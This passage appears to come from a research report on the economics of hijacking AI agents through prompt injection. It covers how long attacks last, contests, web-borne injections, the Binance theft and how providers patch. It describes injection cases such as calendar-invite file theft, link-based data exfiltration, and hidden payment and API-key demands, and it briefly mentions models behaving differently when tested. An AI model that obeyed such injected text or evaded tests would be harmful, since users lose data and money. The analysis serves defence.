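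Working on many models has a drawback for an attack's owner, because a text that works on nine models gives nine groups of defenders a chance to discover it, and a defence that one company publishes may help the others. Gray Swan shares attacks with the companies whose models they target and gives the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Contest attacks are therefore poorly suited to stockpiling, even if they work well during the contest.

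### Old attacks on new models

No published study appears to have tracked a set of attacks on a live product to see when each stops working. The closest studies rerun old attacks on newer models.

When Dziemian and colleagues did this, 45% of their 2,679 attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. So at most about 36% of the attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro still worked on Gemini 3 Pro. The true share is probably lower, since some attacks may have worked only on the newer model.

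This comparison exaggerates how much the model improved, because nobody in the contest wrote attacks for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic notes that models generally do worse against contest attacks when they were among the targets, and it now reports results only for models that were not. But a buyer would face the same problem, because attacks bought for today's model would not have been written for later ones.

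Attack success rates fell more steeply between Claude models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports results from a benchmark of attacks on agents in 19 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6 but only 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview. Even 100 attempts achieved almost nothing against Mythos Preview. Anyone who had stored those attacks would have found nearly all of them useless once their targets switched to the new model.

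Other attacks have lasted longer. Anthropic developed attacks on browser agents by testing them against Claude Opus 4.7, then tried them on newer models, where they still worked if Anthropic left out its additional safeguards. A stored attack can therefore keep working on later models but fail in the finished product, where other software inspects what the agent reads.

An attack's survival on a new model probably depends more on what the maker trained the model to resist than on how capable it is. Dziemian and colleagues compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how often attacks succeeded against them, and the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, though the two had similar science scores. Settings can also matter, since the attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the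 time when it answered at once and 30% when it reasoned first.

Unlike RAND's records, the experiments on agents don't include dates of discovery and disclosure, only the version that each attack beat, so they can't be used to calculate a lifetime in days. The 30-day half-life in the earlier worked comparison is therefore still an assumption.

### A study that could measure survival

A proper study would begin with several hundred attacks that work on named products, and record the date and the version of both model and harness. Researchers would rerun each attack several times every week, because even good attacks sometimes fail. An attack that works half the time will fail five times in a row about 3% of the time, so five failures would justify a second check but would be weak evidence that the attack had stopped working for good.

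The experiments would also need to record why each attack stopped working. The cause matters to a buyer because a new model, a new filter and a change in the harness might differ in whether they disable every attack of a certain kind or only a few. If attacks stop working at a constant rate, about 100 recorded failures would be enough to estimate the half-life to within roughly 20%. Many attack texts share a template and would stop working at the same time, so the study would need more than 100 texts to reach that precision.

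Measuring how long a secret attack lasts raises an ethical problem, because researchers would have to withhold it from the company that could fix it while people continued to use the product. AI companies could avoid this by using past attacks. They keep old versions of their models and have large collections of dated attacks, so they could run each attack against every later version and publish the share that still worked over time, without releasing the attack texts. This would miss attacks that the companies never learned about, but it would be far better than the present evidence.

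Researchers could use a second group of attacks to test how much disclosure matters. They would agree with the agent's maker to report half of the attacks at the start and the rest after, say, 60 days. If both halves stopped working at the same rate, routine updates would be the main threat to a stockpile. If the half reported first failed much sooner, secrecy would be worth paying for.

### Attackers who adapt

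Rerunning old attacks tests a defence against methods its makers could already have seen. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds, changes the attack text and tries again.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested 14 attacks on an AI agent that looks for security flaws in other people's systems. Most disguised a harmful command in different ways. All 14 succeeded despite the agent's existing safeguards, but none did after they added four layers of defence. The new defence took less than 12 milliseconds to run and wrongly blocked less than 0.1% of harmless material. Anyone who had bought the 14 attacks would have suddenly lost their investment. But stopping known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones, and these attacks had themselves beaten an earlier defence.

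*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) addressed that weakness by letting attackers respond to the defences. It included a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences. Participants had to make the agent complete the attacker's task and still finish the user's, a stricter standard than the one for the study's automated attacks. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

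Attackers also kept finding new texts that worked during the later contest. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to exploit. The models didn't change during the contest, so this doesn't show how well attackers would have done against regularly updated models.

When Anthropic released Opus 5, attackers in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% chance of hijacking it within 15 attempts and a 2.8% chance of hijacking Fable 5, The Decoder reported. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figures had risen to 4.8% and 6.5%, although the models had not changed. Some of the added attacks may have been older ones that Anthropic had previously excluded. Some requests in the September test also went to an older model, though Anthropic found that this did not make hijacking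 easier. Even so, a model's good score against one set of attacks doesn't guarantee a similar score against the next.

Companies have begun to automate adaptive attacks. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights to get better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, a method in which AI systems improve by competing. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models scored too well on the usual robustness tests for those tests to measure further progress. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its models before releasing them widely, but a spyware vendor with enough money and skill could build something similar to find weaknesses to exploit.

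### What a buyer could store

A particular attack text may soon stop working, but the ability to find a new one can persist. The evidence that the ability persists is stronger, at least up to mid-2026, because new attacks kept working on models trained to resist old ones. But attack success rates against the best models have become very low, so the ability may become more expensive.

Storing individual texts makes little sense if replacements are cheap. Gray Swan's contest had a $40,000 prize fund and produced 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 per attack. If the fund is divided among the targets by number of attempts, the figure for Opus 4.5, the hardest target, is about $30 per success. These sums understate the cost, because most participants won little or nothing for their time and all had an unusually clear view of the target. But even at a hundred times the Opus 4.5 figure,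 a new attack would cost $3,000, far less than a phone exploit chain.

A template like the simulation one is more useful to own because the owner can adapt it to many agents, but retraining agents against the pattern could weaken every text made from it at once.

The most durable asset is a team or an automated attacker that can produce new techniques. An automated attacker is software, so a vendor could store it, lease it or have it stolen. It would still need regular retraining against new models, so its owner would pay for upkeep, much as the owner of a phone exploit chain does. The experiments therefore suggest that vendors selling a continuing supply of attacks would have an advantage over brokers selling single injections. A buyer might still want a small reserve of tested injections in case a target becomes important before the team can write something new.

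### The limits of laboratory evidence

Contests make hijacking look easier than it is in some respects. Participants in Gray Swan's contest could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this or find it out separately. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

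An intelligence service may also have advantages that contestants lacked. It can spend months on one person, learn which assistant that person uses and send a series of harmless messages before the attack. The contest did not allow attacks to build up over several turns. A contest also doesn't attract people who hope to sell what they find in secret, so the best techniques may be missing from the results.

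Tests of secrecy are limited too. Contest judges checked whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack, but not whether a suspicious employee would have noticed the email, whether a security team would have found the agent's actions in its logs, or whether the method would have stayed hidden through a year of use against 20 people. A government would want to use a stored exploit under those conditions.

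Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which signs inside the model linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5. The audits concerned the model's general conduct, so they don't show that it resists injections better in tests. If it does, the published rates of successful injections are too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model will be reliable in other settings.

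According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan's newest contest is a three-week bounty for injections against the harnesses that customers use, and the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. It should give a better idea of how often attacks get past a complete product. It can't show how long an attack would keep working if it were kept secret, because participants have to hand over their attacks to be paid.

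## Attacks on agents seen in use, and what attackers buy instead

Gray Swan's contestants hijacked agents to win prizes. Other attackers will bother only if an agent gives them something they can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Public evidence of attacks on agents varies in strength. A *demonstration* proves that an attack can work, as EchoLeak did, without harming anyone. An *attempt* is an attack left where strangers' agents may read it, with no proof that it succeeded. In a *confirmed loss*, a victim has lost money or data. Security companies often describe attempts as attacks "in the wild", which can make them sound more successful than they were.

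### Injections on the open web

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a search for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google's Gemini model judged the purpose of each suspicious passage, and researchers checked the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Palo Alto Networks' article on the subject begins with a note asking AI agents not to follow its examples.

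Much of what remained was not criminal either. Some site owners played pranks, such as telling agents to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include extra context or agents to stay away, and one tried to trap agents on a page that never finishes loading. Businesses asked AI assistants to recommend them over competitors. Only a few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, and Google thought these were crude and unlikely to work. It found little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

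The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year, but three months is a short period from which to project a trend. Google also gave only the percentage, so we can't tell whether the group grew from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000, which would matter much more.

The scan's results are decent evidence about careless attackers but very weak evidence about spies. The scan could find only attackers who used familiar phrases on public pages. It left out most social media and could not cover email or shared documents. Someone who wanted one official's files would probably send that official a message, as in EchoLeak, and would have no reason to publish the text where Google could find it.

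One of the marketing injections is more relevant to a market than the malicious ones, because Google thought an automated tool for improving search rankings had generated it. If so, a company may already be selling prompt injection as a small feature of marketing software. This fits the view that single injection texts stop working too quickly to sell separately.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Two of the ten were meant to make agents send money, in one case $5,000. Another was meant to make them delete files, and another to make them reveal an API key, a password that programs use. Sewani considers the $5,000 injection ready for immediate use because it gives the exact amount and steps. But to obey it, an agent would need access to a payment account and permission to send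 a large sum to a stranger without asking.

Several of the ten look like jokes or self-promotion. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to credit the site's author and keep mentioning cows. The request for an API key includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so its author may have written it for an exercise.

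Sewani reports no victims, so these were attempts at most. Sewani takes the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but site owners could also have copied the same example from a blog. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Scams aimed at agents that can pay

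Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that are more clearly criminal. In one, a website posed as documentation for programming software, and hidden text told agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each leading to a similar website. Other sites in the group asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses, SC Media reported.

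Zscaler then tested the scam on an agent of its own, which had a payment tool, no spending limit and no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows that the text could work on a very permissive agent, but it doesn't establish that any agent outside the test paid.

The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the site requested, so Zscaler suspects the scammers had used it for earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it, because the site also offered the same licence to human visitors.

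The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency investments, with hidden text claiming that the copy was genuine. None of the 26 models identified the copy as genuine when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, one model did so when given the copy along with other web pages, and a different model did so when given the copy alone. Getting an assistant to recommend a fake site would be useful to a scammer, but the scammer would still have to deceive the user.

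The small payments suggest these scammers did not have a very valuable exploit. They would need 2,500 payments of $3 to earn $7,500, the most OpenAI offers for a hijack. Some criminals would refuse to deal with OpenAI at any price, and a small charge may stay under an agent's spending limit. Still, someone who could reliably control a popular agent would probably have a better use for it than selling fake licences.

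Later accounts can describe an attempted attack as one that caused losses. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists financial losses among the campaigns' effects, but Zscaler's own report identifies none.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The previous largest crypto theft was $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, according to AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026). Unlike the web scams, the Binance theft caused a confirmed loss, and it involved one of the company's own AI tools.

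By Binance's account, the campaign began in June, about five months before the theft. Constantin (2026) reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers used fake job interviews and a tampered tool for software developers. They also took over AI technology that Binance used internally. Together these methods helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the company's cryptocurrency wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

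*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reported that Binance then rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October and that $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. The attackers may therefore have kept about $3.5 billion. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported suspicions of North Korean involvement the day after the theft, and the FBI later blamed North Korea, according to The Record.

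Fake recruiters and tampered downloads are familiar methods, so the AI tool was the more unusual part of the attack. It may not have been necessary, because the attackers had already spent months inside the company and might have reached the wallet engineers some other way. It is unclear how much time the tool saved them or how much it reduced their risk.

It is also unclear how the attackers took over the tool. They could have fed it a prompt injection or exploited a bug in its harness, and either would count as agent hijacking. If they instead had an employee's login, they could have given the tool orders without an exploit. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blames employees' "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little supervision, which would be another kind of weakness.

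It is unknown whether the attackers bought their method, built it in advance or improvised it. The long campaign gave them time to study the tool once they were inside. They are less likely to have bought the method from a broker, because an exploit for a tool used only at Binance would have just one target. A broker is more plausible if Binance built the tool on a commercial product, since the same exploit might then work against that product's other customers.

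The theft does suggest how much a thief might pay for such an exploit. With $3.5 billion at stake, raising the chance of success by one percentage point would be worth $35 million, more than the $20 million that brokers have advertised for phone exploits. The attackers could not have known in June how much they would keep, so they would have valued the exploit at much less then. Still, large thefts could create demand for agent exploits from buyers who have no interest in surveillance.

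### Attackers using AI and attackers targeting it

Many reports about AI and hacking concern attackers who use AI to break into ordinary systems, and they are easy to mistake for evidence of demand for agent exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a prominent example, a system that its analysts called exploit_agent.

They found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed. It used several language models to compare the code of popular web applications before and after security updates and identify the flaws that the updates had fixed. It then wrote exploits for those flaws and ran them without human help. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google attributed the system to Russian speakers because the code contained comments in Russian, but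 named no group or state. Data from victims suggested that the hackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the intrusions still relied on stolen credentials and systems without the latest updates. AI made the attackers faster but did not change what they attacked. Nothing about exploit_agent suggests that its operators would pay for a way to hijack someone else's agent.

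Automation does affect such a market indirectly, by making other attacks quicker and cheaper, so criminals have less need to buy secret exploits of any kind. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on flaws that a maker has already fixed than to search for new ones. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print servers within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used AI-written exploits reached hundreds of organisations.

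An intelligence service gains less from this. Google notes that the current tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to detect. They also exploit known weaknesses, such as stolen credentials and missing updates, which a spy can't count on finding in one particular target.

Attackers have found more zero-days too. Google counted 22 exploited in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. If AI keeps increasing the supply, conventional exploits may become cheaper, and agent exploits will face more competition from them.

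The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked AI software and its dependencies. Attackers then tried to move from the compromised software into the victims' wider networks, where they could install ransomware or demand money. Attackers have also exploited ordinary bugs in Langflow and Flowise, two programs for building agents. These cases are much better evidence of real attacks than the injections on the open web. They also involve harness bugs, which brokers already trade.

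### Stolen access

Someone who wants to get into a person's email can often buy access. Malware on a victim's computer can copy the browser's session cookies, small files that keep the user logged in. A criminal with the cookies can enter the accounts without a password. Google says in an April 2026 post that attackers bundle, trade and sell this access.

Automation is likely to increase the supply of stolen logins. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers whose agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. Stolen logins are useful even to attackers with a good exploit. In May, Google described a zero-day that criminals had probably developed with AI. It bypassed only the second step of a two-step login, so the attackers still needed a valid username and password.

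Attackers also trade access to AI services, mostly because they want to use the models. In May Google described professional software and automated sign-ups that give attackers anonymous access to premium models, partly by abusing free trials. SecurityBrief US reports that one attacker used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud account, switch on AI services and run their own work there. The attacker wanted the victim's computing power and didn't need to inject instructions into any of the victim's agents to get it.

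A stolen AI account can still replace an agent exploit. If the owner has connected the assistant to email and files, someone who logs in as the owner can ask it for whatever they want. The login keeps working after the company retrains the model, though it may fail when the owner changes the password.

Xanthorox, a criminal AI service that Google described in February 2026, may show how sellers handle short-lived attacks. Its operators claimed to have an independent model, but the service ran on commercial models with their safety rules bypassed. Customers buy the service, so they don't need to know which jailbreak it uses or when the operators switch to another. Pegasus customers likewise did not choose among NSO's exploits. A vendor of agent hijacks could work the same way, although Xanthorox helps people misuse a model and doesn't attack anyone else's agent.

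### When an agent exploit would be cheaper

The i-Soon indictment gives the clearest price for finished access, $10,000 to $75,000 for each compromised email account. This is a better comparison for espionage than the price of a login sold in bulk, because i-Soon's customers wanted particular people's mailboxes. Charging by the account also put much of the risk on i-Soon, whereas a customer who bought an exploit would have to pay even if it failed against the target.

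The range is low compared with the price of phone spyware. NSO's standard European licence cost $7 million for 15 devices at a time, or about $467,000 per device, although customers could switch to new targets during the licence. Phone spyware also gives access to location, calls and the microphone, so a customer who needs only email wastes most of the extra money.

An agent exploit has to compete with the mailbox price. Suppose a team that produces injections costs C a year, attacks N people, spends c preparing for each one and succeeds with a proportion q of them. The average cost of a success is

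(C/N + c) / q

To take invented figures, let the team cost $500,000, preparation cost $1,000 per target and half of the attacks succeed.

| Targets a year | Cost per success |
|---|---|
| 5 | $202,000 |
| 14 | $73,000 |
| 50 | $22,000 |
| 125 | $10,000 |

The team's cost per target would equal i-Soon's highest price at about 14 targets a year and its lowest at 125. A small police force would do better to hire a contractor, but a large intelligence service or a vendor with many customers might save money with its own team. All of these targets would have to use agents that the team knew how to attack. The formula also leaves out the harm from being exposed, which could be serious if half of the attacks fail.

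Besides price, attackers consider what other ways they have to get the data. A government with legal authority over an email provider can demand a target's messages through a court, and a foreign government may prefer to bribe an employee. Agent exploits are most attractive when these routes are closed and stolen logins don't work.

Defences against stolen logins could make that situation more common. In April 2026 Google released a feature for Chrome on Windows that ties a login session to a secret key in the computer's security chip. A thief can copy the session cookie but not the key, so the cookie soon stops working on another machine. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need the cookie, because the agent already has permission to read its owner's mail. The attack may also attract less attention, since an assistant searching its owner's files looks more normal than a login from an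 unknown computer.

The advantage is greatest for agents with access to several systems. A spy who wants a company's plans might otherwise have to steal separate logins for its mail, documents and internal chat. If one agent can search all three, the spy could pay more for access to it than for any single login and still save money. But given EchoLeak's limits, a spy who wants to read everything for months would often be better off with the logins.

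### Governments and spyware vendors

Google (2026) reported in February that it had not seen advanced persistent threats (skilled groups, often state-backed) directly attack leading models or generative AI products. It had seen many attempts by private companies to copy models by querying them repeatedly. Those companies wanted the technology, not users' data.

Some state-linked groups have experience with agents. In its May report, Google described groups testing OpenClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable systems, probably to make their AI-written exploits more reliable. This is another use of AI as a tool, but by learning how OpenClaw works, these groups may also learn how to attack it.

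If the FBI is right to blame North Korea, the Binance theft is the strongest evidence among these cases that a state has turned a victim's AI tool against the victim. It is weaker evidence of a market, because a state group can develop its own methods and keep them to itself. None of the cases involves a known spyware vendor.

The absence of a known vendor would mean more if such work usually came to light quickly. EchoLeak became public in June 2025, about 18 months before December 2026. Suppose that a vendor began hijacking agents that month and that the risk of discovery has been constant since. If discovery takes L months on average, the chance that the operation is still secret is

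e^(−18/L)

FORCEDENTRY was in use for about seven months before Apple learned of it. The chance is 8% if L is seven months and 80% if L is 83 months, the average life that Ablon and Bogart estimated for stockpiled exploits. Someone who started with even odds that a vendor was hijacking agents should lower the probability to about 7% in the first case and 45% in the second.

Neither figure for L fits well. FORCEDENTRY is known only because someone caught it, and exploits that nobody has caught may have lasted much longer. The RAND estimate includes exploits that nobody was using, and a vendor with many customers would be more likely to be discovered. A vendor might also have started well after June 2025, leaving less time for anyone to notice. The lack of known cases so far should therefore only slightly lower confidence that vendors are hijacking agents.

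Much of the evidence of an attack on a cloud-based assistant is in the provider's logs, not on a phone that the victim can hand over, and outside researchers can't examine those logs without the provider's help. The provider is better placed to notice an attack than Apple was, as WhatsApp's discovery of Eden suggests, but it would have to recognise that an ordinary-looking email had caused a search that also looked ordinary.

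## How quickly agent flaws are fixed, and who gains by fixing them

When the provider of a hosted agent blocks an attack, the attack stops working on every customer's agent the same day, whereas a phone exploit keeps working on each phone until its owner installs an update. A buyer of agent exploits would therefore want to know how fast providers fix flaws, and whether a fix removes the weakness or blocks only one way of using it.

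### Dates of report, repair and attack

The table lists agent flaws with dates from researchers, companies and reporters. A dash means none of them gave a date. The last column excludes demonstrations by researchers.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Published | First known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Before June 2025 | Before publication | June 2025 | None known |
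| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | – | – |
| Local file theft, Comet | 22 October 2025 | 11 February 2026, after a failed first patch | 3 March 2026 | – |
| Hidden instructions, Claude in Chrome | December 2025 and January 2026 | Unpatched in August 2026 | August 2026 | – |
| Bug in the Claude in Chrome extension | Late December 2025 | Mid-January 2026 | – | – |
| Hidden instructions, Atlas | January 2026 | Never; OpenAI retired Atlas in July 2026 | August 2026 | – |
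| ClaudeBleed, Claude in Chrome extension | 27 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | – | – |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | – | Early June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | None reported |
| Crafted link, Copilot | – | August 2026 | August 2026 | – |
| Flowise | – | About seven months before the first attack | – | About seven months after the fix |
| Langflow | – | – | – | Within about 20 hours of disclosure |

Anthropic fixed ordinary bugs faster than Microsoft or Perplexity. It took about three weeks to fix one that let any website send instructions to Claude, described in VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. It took nine days to release an update for ClaudeBleed, which let other browser extensions do the same, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. Microsoft took about five months to fix Reprompt,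 The Next Web reported, and Perplexity took 112 days to fix its Comet browser.

Apple fixed FORCEDENTRY in six days, but it knew that NSO was using the exploit, whereas researchers had only demonstrated these agent flaws. Still, the slow cases suggest that hosting a product mainly helps a company deliver a repair faster. The company must first work out what to change, and anyone else who knows the flaw can use it in the meantime.

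### Repairs that close one route

SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required three flaws, could steal an employee's mail and files after one click on a link to Microsoft's own site. Varonis, which found the flaws, explains in *SearchLeak* (2026) that Copilot treated text in the link as a request from the user. A timing bug then let Copilot's answer trigger a web request before a safeguard had processed the answer, and Microsoft's search engine relayed the data to the attacker because of a flaw of its own.

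Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers before Varonis published its findings, and that customers had nothing to install. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports no known attacks. If a buyer had been holding this exploit chain for later use, the fix would have made it useless against every target at once.

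But Varonis had used the same kind of link in Reprompt, an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January, yet in June the technique still worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. In August Microsoft patched another flaw found by Varonis, which could also be exploited with a crafted link, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an AI-generated database entry. So the technique remained useful after at least one patch, although each exploit chain stopped working soon after Microsoft learned of it.

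Perplexity's fix for its Comet browser was more thorough. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, had hidden instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to a website. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that Perplexity then changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files. The model may still follow a stranger's instructions, but code outside the model now blocks this particular action.

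Even that fix took two attempts. Perplexity released its first patch in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files*. Zenity got past it on 27 January by writing the file's address in a different form, and Perplexity patched again on 11 February, according to VPNCentral's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*. Zenity confirmed two days later that the second patch worked, and published in March (SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026)).

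Blocking one action may also leave another way to get the same result. OpenAI had stopped its Atlas browser from clicking the final purchase button. Zenity's injected instructions made Atlas use Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order instead, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

### Software that people run themselves

Flowise and Langflow, two programs for building agents, can run on users' own servers. Attackers began exploiting one Flowise flaw about seven months after a patch was available. They began exploiting a Langflow flaw within about 20 hours of its disclosure, before many users could have reacted.

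Neither attack required a secret flaw. Suppose administrators patch a fifth of the remaining vulnerable servers each month. After seven months, 21% are still exposed (0.8⁷). A criminal who scans the whole internet can still find useful targets among them, but a spy interested in one organisation has only about a one-in-five chance that the old flaw will work there. The spy might still pay for a flaw that has no patch, though less than if no public exploit existed.

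Flaws last longer in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The maker can publish a safer version but cannot change the copies people already have. If a company keeps the same model, settings and surrounding software, an injection that works today should work just as well in three years.

On technical grounds, agents that run on downloadable models are the best targets for a stockpile of exploits. A buyer can download the same model, test each attack thousands of times without a provider watching, and store the ones that work. Reporting a flaw to the model's maker doesn't fix the copies already downloaded.

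The economics are less favourable. Contest attacks transferred easily to weakly defended open-weight models, so a secret attack would have many cheap substitutes. Companies also build their own tools around these models, and a buyer may not know which model and tools a target uses. Hosted assistants have many customers using similar software, which made phones attractive to brokers, but the provider can make a stored exploit useless overnight by fixing the flaw. A stockpile is most plausible for an organisation with a few known, slow-changing targets, and less plausible for a broker that wants to sell the same exploit to many governments.

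### Bug or intended behaviour

Zenity reported its attack on Claude in Chrome to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026. The attack began with an email and could let an attacker read the victim's inbox, share files and take over other accounts. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic classified the report as "informative". *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) explains that reports with this label are acknowledged but receive no payment. The extension bugs led to similar harm, but Anthropic fixed those promptly.

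The difference makes some sense, because a developer whose extension accepts commands from the wrong sender has a specific mistake to correct. Atlas had no easy patch, SecurityWeek explains, because Zenity's attack relied on what the browser was built to do. OpenAI acknowledged Zenity's report, then retired Atlas in July, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. It is unclear whether security influenced that decision.

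Other companies disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Zenity also tested Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some companies made repairs and others described the behaviour as intended. In a separate study of AI browsers, University of Washington researchers worried that an agent could store a hostile instruction in its memory, lose track of where it came from and obey it later. OpenAI and Perplexity declined their report, Anthropic and Firefox did not respond, and Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed it with them. Firefox AI Mode was the least risky browser in that study and also the least capable.

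"Unpatched" may understate how much Anthropic has changed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes filters that scan what Claude reads and a separate check that compares each action with the user's request. Attacks from professional testers succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Opus 4.5 without these safeguards, and 16.7% of the time with the filters available in November 2025. With the newer filters and the action check, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. It is unclear whether the tests included Zenity's attacks.

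Anthropic cites these defences as its reason for releasing the product to all paying customers, and Claude can now act in the browser without asking for approval each time. A company that wants its agents to do more unsupervised work has a commercial reason to make them harder to hijack.

### Who bears the loss

When someone hijacks an agent, the victims usually bear the immediate loss. Their mail leaks or their money disappears, while the provider may lose only some customers and some of its reputation. Let L be the expected loss from leaving a weakness in place, s the share that falls on the provider, and C the cost of the repair, including the value of any features it removes. A provider that considers only its own finances will make the repair if

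sL > C

whereas customers and provider together would benefit whenever L > C. To take invented figures, suppose the expected loss is $50 million, the provider would bear 10% of it, and the repair costs $20 million. The repair would save $30 million overall, but the provider would lose $15 million by making it.

Large corporate customers can raise s by refusing to buy a product they consider unsafe or by writing compensation into contracts. Individuals have less influence. This suggests that providers will protect business assistants better than consumer ones, although SearchLeak shows that a business product can remain vulnerable after its consumer version has been fixed.

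The same calculation affects the supply of exploits. A researcher whose report earns no money and leads to no repair still has a working technique. Zenity could attract customers by presenting its findings at a conference, but a researcher with nothing to advertise gains less from publishing and would have more reason to consider a broker's offer.

### What a provider can see

A hosted agent's provider can see far more than a phone maker can, because it handles the text the agent reads and the actions it takes. Anthropic trains Claude on a growing library of attacks, some of which come from monitoring real use. An attack that succeeds goes into the library, and Anthropic uses it to improve the next model and the safeguards on current ones. A buyer who uses a stored injection therefore risks teaching the provider to stop others like it.

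Attackers can also be detected while they prepare. To attack Comet, Zenity set up one Google account for the attacker and another for the victim, then revised the attack text until it worked reliably with many ordinary requests. After that, one invitation was enough for a real target. Zenity calls this process noisy and a good opportunity to spot attackers. A spyware vendor would leave similar traces, perhaps weeks before it chose a victim.

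After discovering one hijack, a provider could also search its logs for earlier uses of the same technique and warn other victims. But it may have promised business customers not to keep or read their data, in which case it couldn't search those customers' logs.

A targeted attack is also easy to miss among ordinary requests. Suppose a provider handles 50 million agent tasks a day and its filter wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. Its staff would face 50,000 false alarms a day. A vendor that attacks 20 people a week would add only about three real alerts a day, even if the filter caught every attack. Providers can narrow the search by focusing on tasks in which an agent reads a stranger's message and then sends private data somewhere new, but some legitimate tasks do the same.

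### Where researchers can report a flaw

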